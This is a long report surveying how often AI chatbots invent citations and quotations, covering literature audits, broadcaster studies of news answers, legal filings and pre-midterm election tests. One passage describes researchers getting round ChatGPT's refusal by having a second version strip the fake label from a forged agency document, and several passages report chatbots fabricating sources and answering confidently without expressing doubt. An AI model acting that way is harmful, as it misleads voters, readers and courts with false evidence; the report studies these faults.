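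The counts include citations in the models' written reasoning, which chatbots often hide or shorten, and a paper that a model mentions three times can be counted three times. A user would therefore see fewer invented citations than the table shows.

Son and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned to cite during training with search tools and kept citing without them. They did not test this, and the older and newer models differ in many other ways. But the pattern resembles Naboulsi's finding that post-training raises fabrication partly by making models cite more often.

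In a separate experiment, a longer prompt cut the share of Qwen3 30B's answers with fabricated citations from 38% to 7%. The prompt told the model to commit to a full solution and forbade it to survey the literature, appeal to "standard" results, or conclude that the problem was unsolved. So forbidding a model to admit failure doesn't have to lead to invented sources if the same prompt steers it away from citing.

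### What reaches published papers

Two large audits of the scientific literature give very different totals. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 146,932 nonexistent citations entered four collections of papers in 2025. (This is a different group from the one that tested date limits.) In an earlier audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026.

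Both audits show a steep rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares them and gives the Lancet figures by year. About 1 paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

#### Why the totals differ

Zhao and colleagues searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their program looked up each title in two large indexes, discarded references to non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

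Some references always fail such a search because of typing errors, obscure journals or badly extracted text. The researchers therefore measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the rise above that level as hallucination. By August 2025, this rise was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN.

The figure of 146,932 false references is a projection. The data stop in August 2025, and the researchers assumed that the trend continued to December. They also checked only a tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, and their estimate for that archive appears to be scaled up from this sample. PubMed Central accounts for 8,140 of the 12,738 false citations estimated for August, or nearly two-thirds.

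That one month's estimate is twice what the Lancet audit found in the same archive over more than three years. Much of the gap probably exists because the two audits could detect different kinds of fabrication. Topaz and colleagues describe the fabrications they flagged as invented titles and authors attached to the identifiers of unrelated papers. An invented reference with no identifier would not fit that description, but it would add to Zhao and colleagues' count of unmatched titles.

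The larger estimate is more sensitive to small errors. It implies about 3 million references a month in PubMed Central, so if ordinary matching failures had risen by 0.05 percentage points since 2022, about 1,500 more real references a month would be wrongly counted as invented. But the program also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed invented references that other authors had copied. The Lancet total is best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues give a better idea of the scale, but with much more uncertainty.

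#### AI, paper mills and careless authors

People cited nonexistent papers before chatbots existed. *GhostCite* also audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. One of these papers, published in 2022, cites a paper called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid citation, including citations of real papers with badly wrong titles. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. If the earlier average reflects ordinary human error, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 would have had an invalid citation even without chatbots.

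Zhao and colleagues subtract an earlier baseline, which removes this kind of error as long as its rate has not changed. They also have other evidence that AI caused the rise. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held for individual papers. But authors who use AI may also be less careful in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that a model wrote the false references.

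Paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers for sale, are another possible source, but findings by Zhao and colleagues suggest they are not the main one. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references had no match rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.018 points. If paper mills were mainly responsible, one might expect the false references to be concentrated in a small number of papers.

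This makes mass-produced papers an unlikely explanation for most of the rise, but it doesn't rule out paper mills that mix a few invented citations into a mostly real reference list. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers. Mill customers might have short publication records, but so do students and other newcomers.

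The Lancet audit identifies individual false references, which makes it stronger evidence that each reference is wrong, but not stronger evidence of who or what produced it. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of published papers cannot show which models were involved. In their later test, models given passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print usually invented a different one. This fits the idea that models make up a new reference each time, but it can't show that a model wrote the original.

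An invented reference reaches print only if nobody checks it, so AI and carelessness can both explain the same error. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted to copying reference details without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations were in accepted papers, because the site accepts far more papers than it rejects.

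Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This fits *GhostCite*'s survey, in which 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Careful checks have found few invented citations, but the number is growing. *Testing Our Foundations* reviewed 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. The count at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

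Some venues now penalise authors for invented references. ICLR, a major AI conference, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without review. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

In *GhostCite*'s audit, 16 research assistants needed about a month to check the 2,530 citations that software had flagged. They found that 1,301 were real academic works, 490 were websites, software or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. A conference that acted on the flags alone would have been wrong about 71% of them.

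## How often quotations are invented or given to the wrong person

Researchers have measured invented quotations far less than invented citations. One audit of citations covered 111 million references, whereas the largest study of quotations found 1,053 chatbot answers that contained quotations. Most of the figures come from two studies of answers about the news, though Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, has also counted misattributed quotations in answers about elections. The news studies don't separate invented quotations from real ones that a chatbot altered.

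The problem dates from the early days of ChatGPT. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a UCLA law professor, asked it for examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, with quotations from newspaper articles. Three of the five examples appeared to be false and quoted articles that the named newspapers had never published. One of the three falsely accused a real professor. ChatGPT answered from its training data alone, so it had no articles to copy from. Chatbots now usually search the web for such questions, and later studies mainly test how accurately they quote the pages they find.

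### What broadcasters found in news answers

The BBC published the earlier of the two studies in February 2025. It put 100 questions, chosen from popular Google searches, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search tool Perplexity. Each prompt asked for BBC News sources where possible, and the BBC lifted the blocks that normally keep these products off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists then rated 362 answers without knowing which product had written them, and found a significant fault of some kind in 51%.

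In the 62 AI answers that quoted BBC articles, journalists found eight quotations that differed from the original or did not appear in the article cited. The BBC divided eight by 62 to get 13%, but its summary described this as the share of quotations that were faulty. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, repeated that description. If the answers contained two BBC quotations each on average, only about 6.5% of the quotations were faulty. If some answers contained more than one of the eight, the share of answers with a faulty quotation was also below 13%.

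The count also includes altered quotations and quotations credited to the wrong article. Perplexity changed "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul" in a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne, who had recently died. In another answer, it quoted a police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley. The quotation came from a BBC article, but not the one Perplexity cited.

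The BBC then ran a larger round of testing with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 organisations from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four products from the earlier round, again asking them to use its own material as a source. The organisations' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

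Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant fault in the quoted material. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. These figures imply a rate of about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Across all 2,709 answers, with or without quotations, the rate is just under 5%.

The BBC's 13% and the EBU's later 12% were counted differently, so their similarity does not show a lack of progress. The BBC counted every altered or missing quotation, while the EBU counted answers in which a journalist judged the fault to be significant. The EBU also included quotations credited to the wrong speaker. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant fault of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, but the EBU did not make that comparison for quotations.

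The EBU does not report how many of the faulty quotations were invented, altered or misattributed. Its examples include all three:

| Product | Quotation in the answer | What the broadcaster found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Viktor Orbán is "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | The phrase is not in the cited source |
| Perplexity | "EU membership criteria remain unmet" by Türkiye | The original was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation" |
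| ChatGPT | Justin Trudeau called US tariffs a "stupid trade war" | Trudeau said "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
| ChatGPT | Volodymyr Zelensky called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister, said it |

These errors vary in seriousness. The error involving Trudeau leaves his opinion more or less intact, but the altered quotation about Türkiye changes a refusal to negotiate over the criteria into a finding that the country has not met them.

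Sourcing faults were more common than faulty quotations. The journalists found significant sourcing faults in 31% of all answers, including claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources. Gemini's rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 54% of Gemini's answers, a claim about the sources was wrong or impossible to verify. One answer attributed its explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC.

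The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material. Naming CBC in the text appears to satisfy that instruction, just as writing a suitable year satisfied the date limits that Zhao, Tang and Qian set for references. If the EBU is right, people who ask about the news without naming a source should see this fault less often.

When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash, so its figures describe much older models than people use now.

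### Real words credited to the wrong source

A user may have genuine words and want to know where they came from, as Wiener did when he asked Gemini about the Minnesota passage. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on this kind of task in February 2025, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

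The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The AI tools still answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

The test measures misattribution rather than invented quotations, because the user supplied a real excerpt in every query. The overall figure covers more than misattribution, since the researchers also marked answers down for a wrong web address. Grok 3, for example, often identified the right article but linked to a page that did not exist. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 queries, a narrower figure that counts only misattribution.

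Except for Copilot, which declined more often than it answered, the tools seldom expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined. The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mostly because they declined less often. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that common tests reward guessing, although the Tow Center did not examine how any of the tools were trained.

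Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their websites, so a tool might have had no way to find the excerpted article, in which case it should have declined to answer. The researchers also ran each query only once, so they could not tell whether a tool would have named the same wrong source again or a different one each time. This matters to anyone hoping to catch the error by asking twice.

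### False quotations in court

In court, a party often has good reason to check its opponent's quotations, because it gains by showing that one is false. Charlotin's database therefore contains many examples. It lists false quotations separately from invented cases and from real cases that a party misrepresented. Burton explains in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* that "false quotes" include nonexistent quotations, inaccurate wording and words credited to the wrong source.

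Three entries show how the types combine. The figures for *Mata v. Avianca* come from Charlotin's best-known entry, and the other two cases are from 2025:

| Case | Invented case law | False quotations | Misrepresented case law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For *LaRoche*, Charlotin recorded a false quotation from case law but no invented case. A program that checked only whether the cited cases existed would probably have found nothing wrong. The Vermont court required the lawyer to file a copy of its order in each of the lawyer's pending cases in the state's Superior Court.

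The false-quotation column probably leaves out many invented quotations. The nonexistent decisions in *Mata* came with quotations, but the entry lists only one false quotation. Charlotin seems to count words quoted from an invented case as part of the invented case. This may partly explain why fabricated citations were the most frequent type in a Social Science Space analysis of cases up to December 2025, though false quotations were also common.

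*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. But the quarterly figures fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

Some of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in it on October 10. The database grew by 150 cases over about the next six weeks, which is more than the 117 recorded for the fourth quarter to date. Some of the additions must be older decisions, and the counts for recent quarters will probably keep rising for a while as Charlotin finds more of them.

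None of these figures is a rate. To enter the database, a false quotation has to go unnoticed by the person filing it, be noticed by the judge or the other side, and appear in a decision that Charlotin can find. He finds more such decisions in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases, about two-thirds of the total. Nobody knows how many filings contained errors that no one caught.

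Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, either. The 2,334 cases would be 0.23% of a million such filings, or 0.02% of ten million. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", which may well be right, but we can't confirm it from the database. We also can't use the database to rank models, because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers give the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

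### Where published quotations went wrong

Cases from journalism and publishing can't be used to calculate a rate, but some show how a false quotation got into print. The New York Times misquoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre after an AI tool summarised his views and put the summary in quotation marks. The reporter did not check it against anything Poilievre had said. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects examples of AI errors on his blog, reproduced the newspaper's correction from May 2026. According to the correction, the article now quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, and he did not call politicians who changed allegiance "turncoats" in that speech. Even without the quotation marks, the article would have needed some evidence for the word.

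Rosenbaum says that some of the quotation errors in *The Future of Truth* arose during editing. A writer can copy a passage correctly and check it, only for a model to change the wording when it edits the chapter. Writers who check quotations while taking notes would therefore need to check them again after the last edit.

A third case involved Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who had gone on to run the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. His article about a CJR project on the future of journalism quoted eight people, supposedly from the project. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, suspected that AI had produced parts of the article. According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), the quotations were not in the project, and van den Bos could not find them anywhere else.

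Van den Bos then found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts on Vandermeersch's newsletter, or 28%. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. The figure covers one writer's posts, which van den Bos checked because he already suspected a problem, so it doesn't show how common such errors are among journalists who use AI.

Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and worked from them. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's writer, one of the eight people quoted, replied that there was nothing to paraphrase because the remarks did not exist. The reply is convincing for these eight quotations, because removing the quotation marks from an invented remark still leaves a false account of what somebody thinks. Vandermeersch's explanation may fit some of the other posts better, where he said the words reflected his interpretation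 of what people had said.

In all three cases, somebody treated an AI tool's output as the source. Opening the speech, book or report after the last AI step would probably have exposed most of the errors, though CJR's writer took some time to establish that a remark was missing. When she searched for where she might have said it, Google's AI Overviews directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject.

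### Why finding the right page is not enough

Retrieval gives the model real words to copy, but the model still writes them token by token, so the copy may not be exact. If it copied each word correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-word quotation would be exact about 90% of the time and a 50-word quotation about 78%. Perplexity seems to have made this kind of error with the Payne family's statement, where it replaced one adjective, added "always" and reversed the order of two words.

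News articles mix direct speech with the reporter's own account of what people said, often in the same sentence. A model generates quotation marks as tokens, like words, and can put them around either. ChatGPT probably did this with Trudeau's remarks. Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought that ChatGPT had probably extended the quotation to the reporters' words. A model could make this mistake even when it uses the correct article.

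A model can name the wrong speaker in the same way. The source that ChatGPT cited for "balanced and fair" correctly attributed the words to Svyrydenko, but a page about a Ukrainian minerals deal is likely to mention Zelensky often, and his name is a likely one to come next.

Specialist legal research products with retrieval also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%, in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those rates cover all kinds of false or unsupported answers, so the rate for quotations alone could be much lower.

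### Matching quotations against the source

If the source is available as text, a simple program can check the wording of a quotation without using a language model:

1. Find each passage in quotation marks and the source that the answer cites for it.
2. Put the passage and the source into the same format, so that differences in spacing, capital letters or the style of quotation marks don't matter.
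3. Split the passage wherever the writer has marked an omission or insertion.
4. Search the source for each piece, and flag any piece that is missing.

This would catch the phrase about Putin's bridgehead, the altered line about Türkiye and the Payne statement. It would also flag Perplexity's quotation about Mosley, because the article it cited did not contain those words. A person would then have to find out that the words were genuine and only the link was wrong.

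This works only if the program requires an exact match, even though it will then flag some harmless edits. A similarity score cannot distinguish a change that reverses the meaning from one that corrects a stammer. The original and altered Payne statements contain 22 distinct words between them and share 19, which is a similarity of 86% by the measure Naser used for titles. Dropping "not" from a sentence of 20 different words leaves a similarity of 95%.

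Exact matching also has limits. "Balanced and fair" would pass because the words are in the source and the program does not check who said them. Very short quotations can pass by coincidence. Translated quotations would have been a constant problem in a study like the EBU's, which covered 14 languages. The program also cannot check words that an answer copies without quotation marks. The American broadcaster NPR found that Perplexity sometimes mixed direct quotations and paraphrases without distinguishing them.

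Checking that a quotation matches its source does not show whether the source was meant seriously. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news reporting. It got some of the wording wrong, but an exact quotation would have been just as misleading.

A match also cannot show that the source is right. For example, a program that compared a new article with one of Vandermeersch's faulty posts would confirm an invented quotation that appeared in both. A check against the speaker's own speech, recording or publication is much stronger.

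The copy of the source also has to come from somewhere other than the model. When the judge and the opposing lawyers in *Mata* questioned the invented cases, the lawyers who had cited them submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

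## What tests of election answers have found

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Their headline error rates range from zero to 90%, mainly because they counted different things. Most of the errors were outdated rules, incomplete answers or biased wording. Only Forum AI seems to have counted quotations credited to the wrong person, and its count is approximate.

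### Quotations credited to the wrong person

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions about the news and graded 12,542 answers. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a reprint of Bloomberg's May 2026 story, reports that nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained such errors, as did nearly 52% of Grok's.

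According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI found that the chatbots wrongly attributed quotations to public figures "hundreds of times", and that Claude did so most often. Neither the article nor Forum AI's announcement gives the exact number or the total number of quotations in the answers, so we can't calculate what share of the quotations were misattributed.

If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, and each case came from a different answer, then roughly 1.6% to 7.2% of all answers contained a misattributed quotation. The share would be lower if some answers contained several. The EBU's figure for news answers, just under 5%, falls within this range, but it also includes altered and invented quotations. Forum AI's count seems to cover all its news topics, so the rate for elections alone could be different.

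In Forum AI's published example, Claude misattributed quotations rather than inventing them. It credited two quotations about Democrats' presence on social media to Raul Grijalva, an Arizona congressman who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to his daughter Adelita Grijalva, who succeeded him in Congress. Statement's account doesn't mention her, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude had made the quotations up.

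Comparing the wording with NPR's article would not have exposed this error or the one in which ChatGPT credited words to Zelensky. Claude may have named the father because he had served in Congress for much longer and his name was more familiar, but Forum AI does not explain the error.

AI models graded the answers that Forum AI calls "expert-judged". Experts, including former cabinet officials and journalists, defined what a good answer looks like, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. If the judges were no better than that on factual accuracy, the lowest error rates are very uncertain. ChatGPT's rate was about 9%, which is smaller than the 14% of cases where judges and experts disagreed. Random grading mistakes probably don't explain why the rates for Gemini (25%), Claude (41%) and Grok (43%) were so much higher than ChatGPT's.

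#### What the 90% figure combines

Forum AI claims that an answer about the midterms has a 90% chance of being flawed. It counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, clearly leans towards one party or cites a foreign state-controlled news outlet. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54%, or three-fifths of the flawed answers, were flawed only because of bias or sources.

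Even the 90% figure is hard to reconstruct from the other published figures. Across all topics, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Together, these faults could affect at most about 70% of answers. Either election answers did much worse on at least one test, or the 90% includes other kinds of source. The second is possible because Bloomberg's story describes the third fault as "source selection", and more than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or a consulting firm.

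Forum AI also reports errors in about a third of answers on "voting-relevant" topics, which include Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures. Errors were more common on breaking news (44%) than on questions whose answers rarely change (26%). Neither the 90% nor the one-in-three figure measures how often a chatbot would give a voter the wrong registration deadline.

### Broken links and made-up documents

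In August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published a brief on chatbots and election disinformation. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and asked the major chatbots about those theories. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

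One in three answers had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. If those fractions are exact, one in six had both.

Some of the bad citations in this test may have been correct references to pages that had since been deleted, rather than inventions. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to government sources, including the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Many were broken because the Trump administration had taken the pages down.

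Without a search for archived copies, like the one by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, the one-in-three figure is only an upper limit on the share of answers with invented sources. The true share is probably much lower, because the figure also includes answers that cited real pages that did not support the claim.

A May 2024 investigation by the German newsroom Correctiv found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated sources in answers to political questions, according to Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Some of the questions concerned that year's European Parliament elections.

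The Brennan Center also tested whether chatbots would help someone who wanted false evidence. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a federal agency document showing a cover-up of fraud in the 2024 election. A version of ChatGPT that reasons before answering refused, but offered a joke document from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", labeled as fake. The researchers accepted, then gave the result to a faster version of ChatGPT, which removed the label and changed the department's name to the Department of Homeland Security.

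This produced a document falsely attributed to a real agency, but the researchers set out to get one, so it doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors by accident. In a part of the study closer to ordinary use, the researchers showed chatbots AI-generated images and asked whether they were real. The chatbots often said they were, linked them to actual events and credited real people as the photographers. Norden gave no rate for these false credits, which resemble the false names that Gemini gave Wiener.

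### Outdated and inaccurate voting rules

Most election tests measure whether chatbots give correct voting instructions. An early one came from the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Experts tested five leading models (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*).

Proof News reported in an article of the same title that the experts found nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. OpenAI had promised to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of the answers collected from GPT-4 mentioned the site. All of these models are obsolete, and their error rates are much higher than those researchers found for voting questions in 2026.

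#### From 8% to zero

*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, reports the largest improvement. The group put common voter questions to ChatGPT and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. In September and October 2025, it found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google's 216 answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers.

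The result is encouraging for ChatGPT but less informative about Google, because during the second round Google began replacing its written summaries on election questions with a bare list of links. Such a list contains no claims about deadlines or polling places, so it can't be wrong about them. All 79 Google answers that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing were lists of links, as were many of Google's other answers.

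The second round also covered three states instead of six, which makes the two rounds harder to compare. Even if the other 323 answers had all contained written explanations, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Many of the answers were to the same few questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

When States United asked Google AI why the format had changed, it replied that the aims included reducing hallucinations and making AI search easier to monetise. Like Gemini's explanation of its errors to Wiener, this reply is weak evidence of the real reasons. Quoting it as Google's own explanation could be a false attribution.

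A correct answer could still fail to tell users where to confirm it. ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers. That figure was 88.2% when users asked for their polling place, probably because ChatGPT couldn't answer that question without the voter's address.

#### A stricter test in ten states

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, also marked answers down for leaving things out. Their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial questions based on disputed or false claims. Each model received every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

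Before grading the ordinary questions, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each one, including exceptions and pending changes to the law. The table shows the share of each model's answers that they judged accurate and complete. (The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude come from the drops that the study reports.)

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
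| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. DeepSeek based 20% of its English answers on past elections.

The researchers conclude that 12% of the English answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could have misled people and affected their ability to vote. That figure excludes answers they graded as incomplete, meaning the main point was correct but a voter who followed the answer could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. With those included, about 28% of the English answers could lead someone to lose their vote.

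The study's "inaccurate" class comes closest to measuring invention. It includes answers that made up a requirement, deadline, document or contact, but also answers that contradicted the official rules in other ways or presented a conditional outcome as automatic. Therefore, if the grading was right, at most about 6% of English answers were inaccurate because they invented a rule.

These rates probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers chose states partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits and election controversies. They also asked each question only once per language, so some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

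#### The October test covered by NPR

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's coverage of the results. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

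The 13.9% is close to the 12% in the ten-state study, but the two groups judged harm differently. The ten-state researchers treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, while IFPG's figures imply that fewer than half were. The harm can depend on the direction of the error. A voter who thinks a registration deadline is a week earlier than it is just registers early. Claude made the more harmful mistake for Michigan's 4th congressional district by giving deadlines later than the real ones, so voters who relied on it could miss them.

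Error rates also varied widely between chatbots. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information roughly one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven received the same number of questions, the overall average implies a rate of about 7% for the other four.

### Invented races and missing candidates

A chatbot can also list someone as a candidate for an office they aren't seeking. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe how the Washington Post asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. They analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides.

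ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Amazon's Alexa+ listed the New York seat of Senator Chuck Schumer, which was not up for election. For an address in Wyoming, Claude began its answer with "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction. Like many fabricated citations, the false race was a plausible combination of real names.

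The error rate again depends on how one counts missing answers. The guides did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of cases. Of the guides that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district.

Some of the errors came from web pages the chatbots found. ChatGPT assigned an address in Burke County, Georgia, to the wrong district and cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site contained the same mistake, so checking the citation would not have exposed it. Its owner told the Post that it was "a small beta site" run by "a guy with a laptop".

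Other answers named only real candidates for the right office but left some out. In States United's second round, ChatGPT's lists were incomplete for 88.9% of questions about candidates for governor, 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete for 44.4% of the questions about governor.

These percentages come from very few answers. The breakdowns by chatbot and by state are consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 9 for Google. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and others could still file, accounts for 9 of those 20 incomplete lists. The study shows that chatbots struggled to list a large and changing field of candidates, but it doesn't give a reliable national rate.

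States United did not count an incomplete list of candidates as a factual error, so it found no errors in a round where the answers left out many candidates. These omissions can still give voters a false impression. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United describes answers that name the Republican and the Democrat but no third-party candidates, so the voter "thinks these are the [only] two people running."

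### Leading questions and repeated pressure

Chatbots did much better when researchers tried to get them to endorse familiar false claims. De la Fuente and colleagues asked five adversarial questions per state, on topics such as voting by noncitizens, tampering with voter rolls and fraud with mail ballots. No model affirmed the claims in more than 2 of its 50 English answers (4%). Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers, and Gemini in 18%. The results in Spanish were similar.

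Each of these conversations contained only one question, so the study does not show whether the models would have given in later in a longer conversation. A language model graded the answers. Analysts checked 5% of its decisions and judged them between 92% and 100% accurate. The grading model also flagged answers that seemed to contain fabricated figures, but the analysts did not check those flags, so the flags can't be used to calculate how often the models invented figures.

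According to Hendrix, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even when the Brennan Center's researchers kept pressing. The result surprised Norden, who had expected chatbots to become a new source of election misinformation because they tend to agree with users. The chatbots often praised the users' patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions, but still disagreed with the claims.

Half of the chatbot answers in the Brennan Center's test had a fault, because a chatbot can reject a conspiracy theory and still support its answer with a wrong fact or a bad source. Norden worried that such mistakes could make a correct rebuttal less convincing.

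The theories were also old, so a model had plenty of published rebuttals to draw on. Norden argued that new claims will mostly repeat the same themes, which may well be true of claims about rigged machines and stuffed ballot boxes. Existing rebuttals are less likely to help with a made-up quotation from a local candidate, because there may be nothing published about it.

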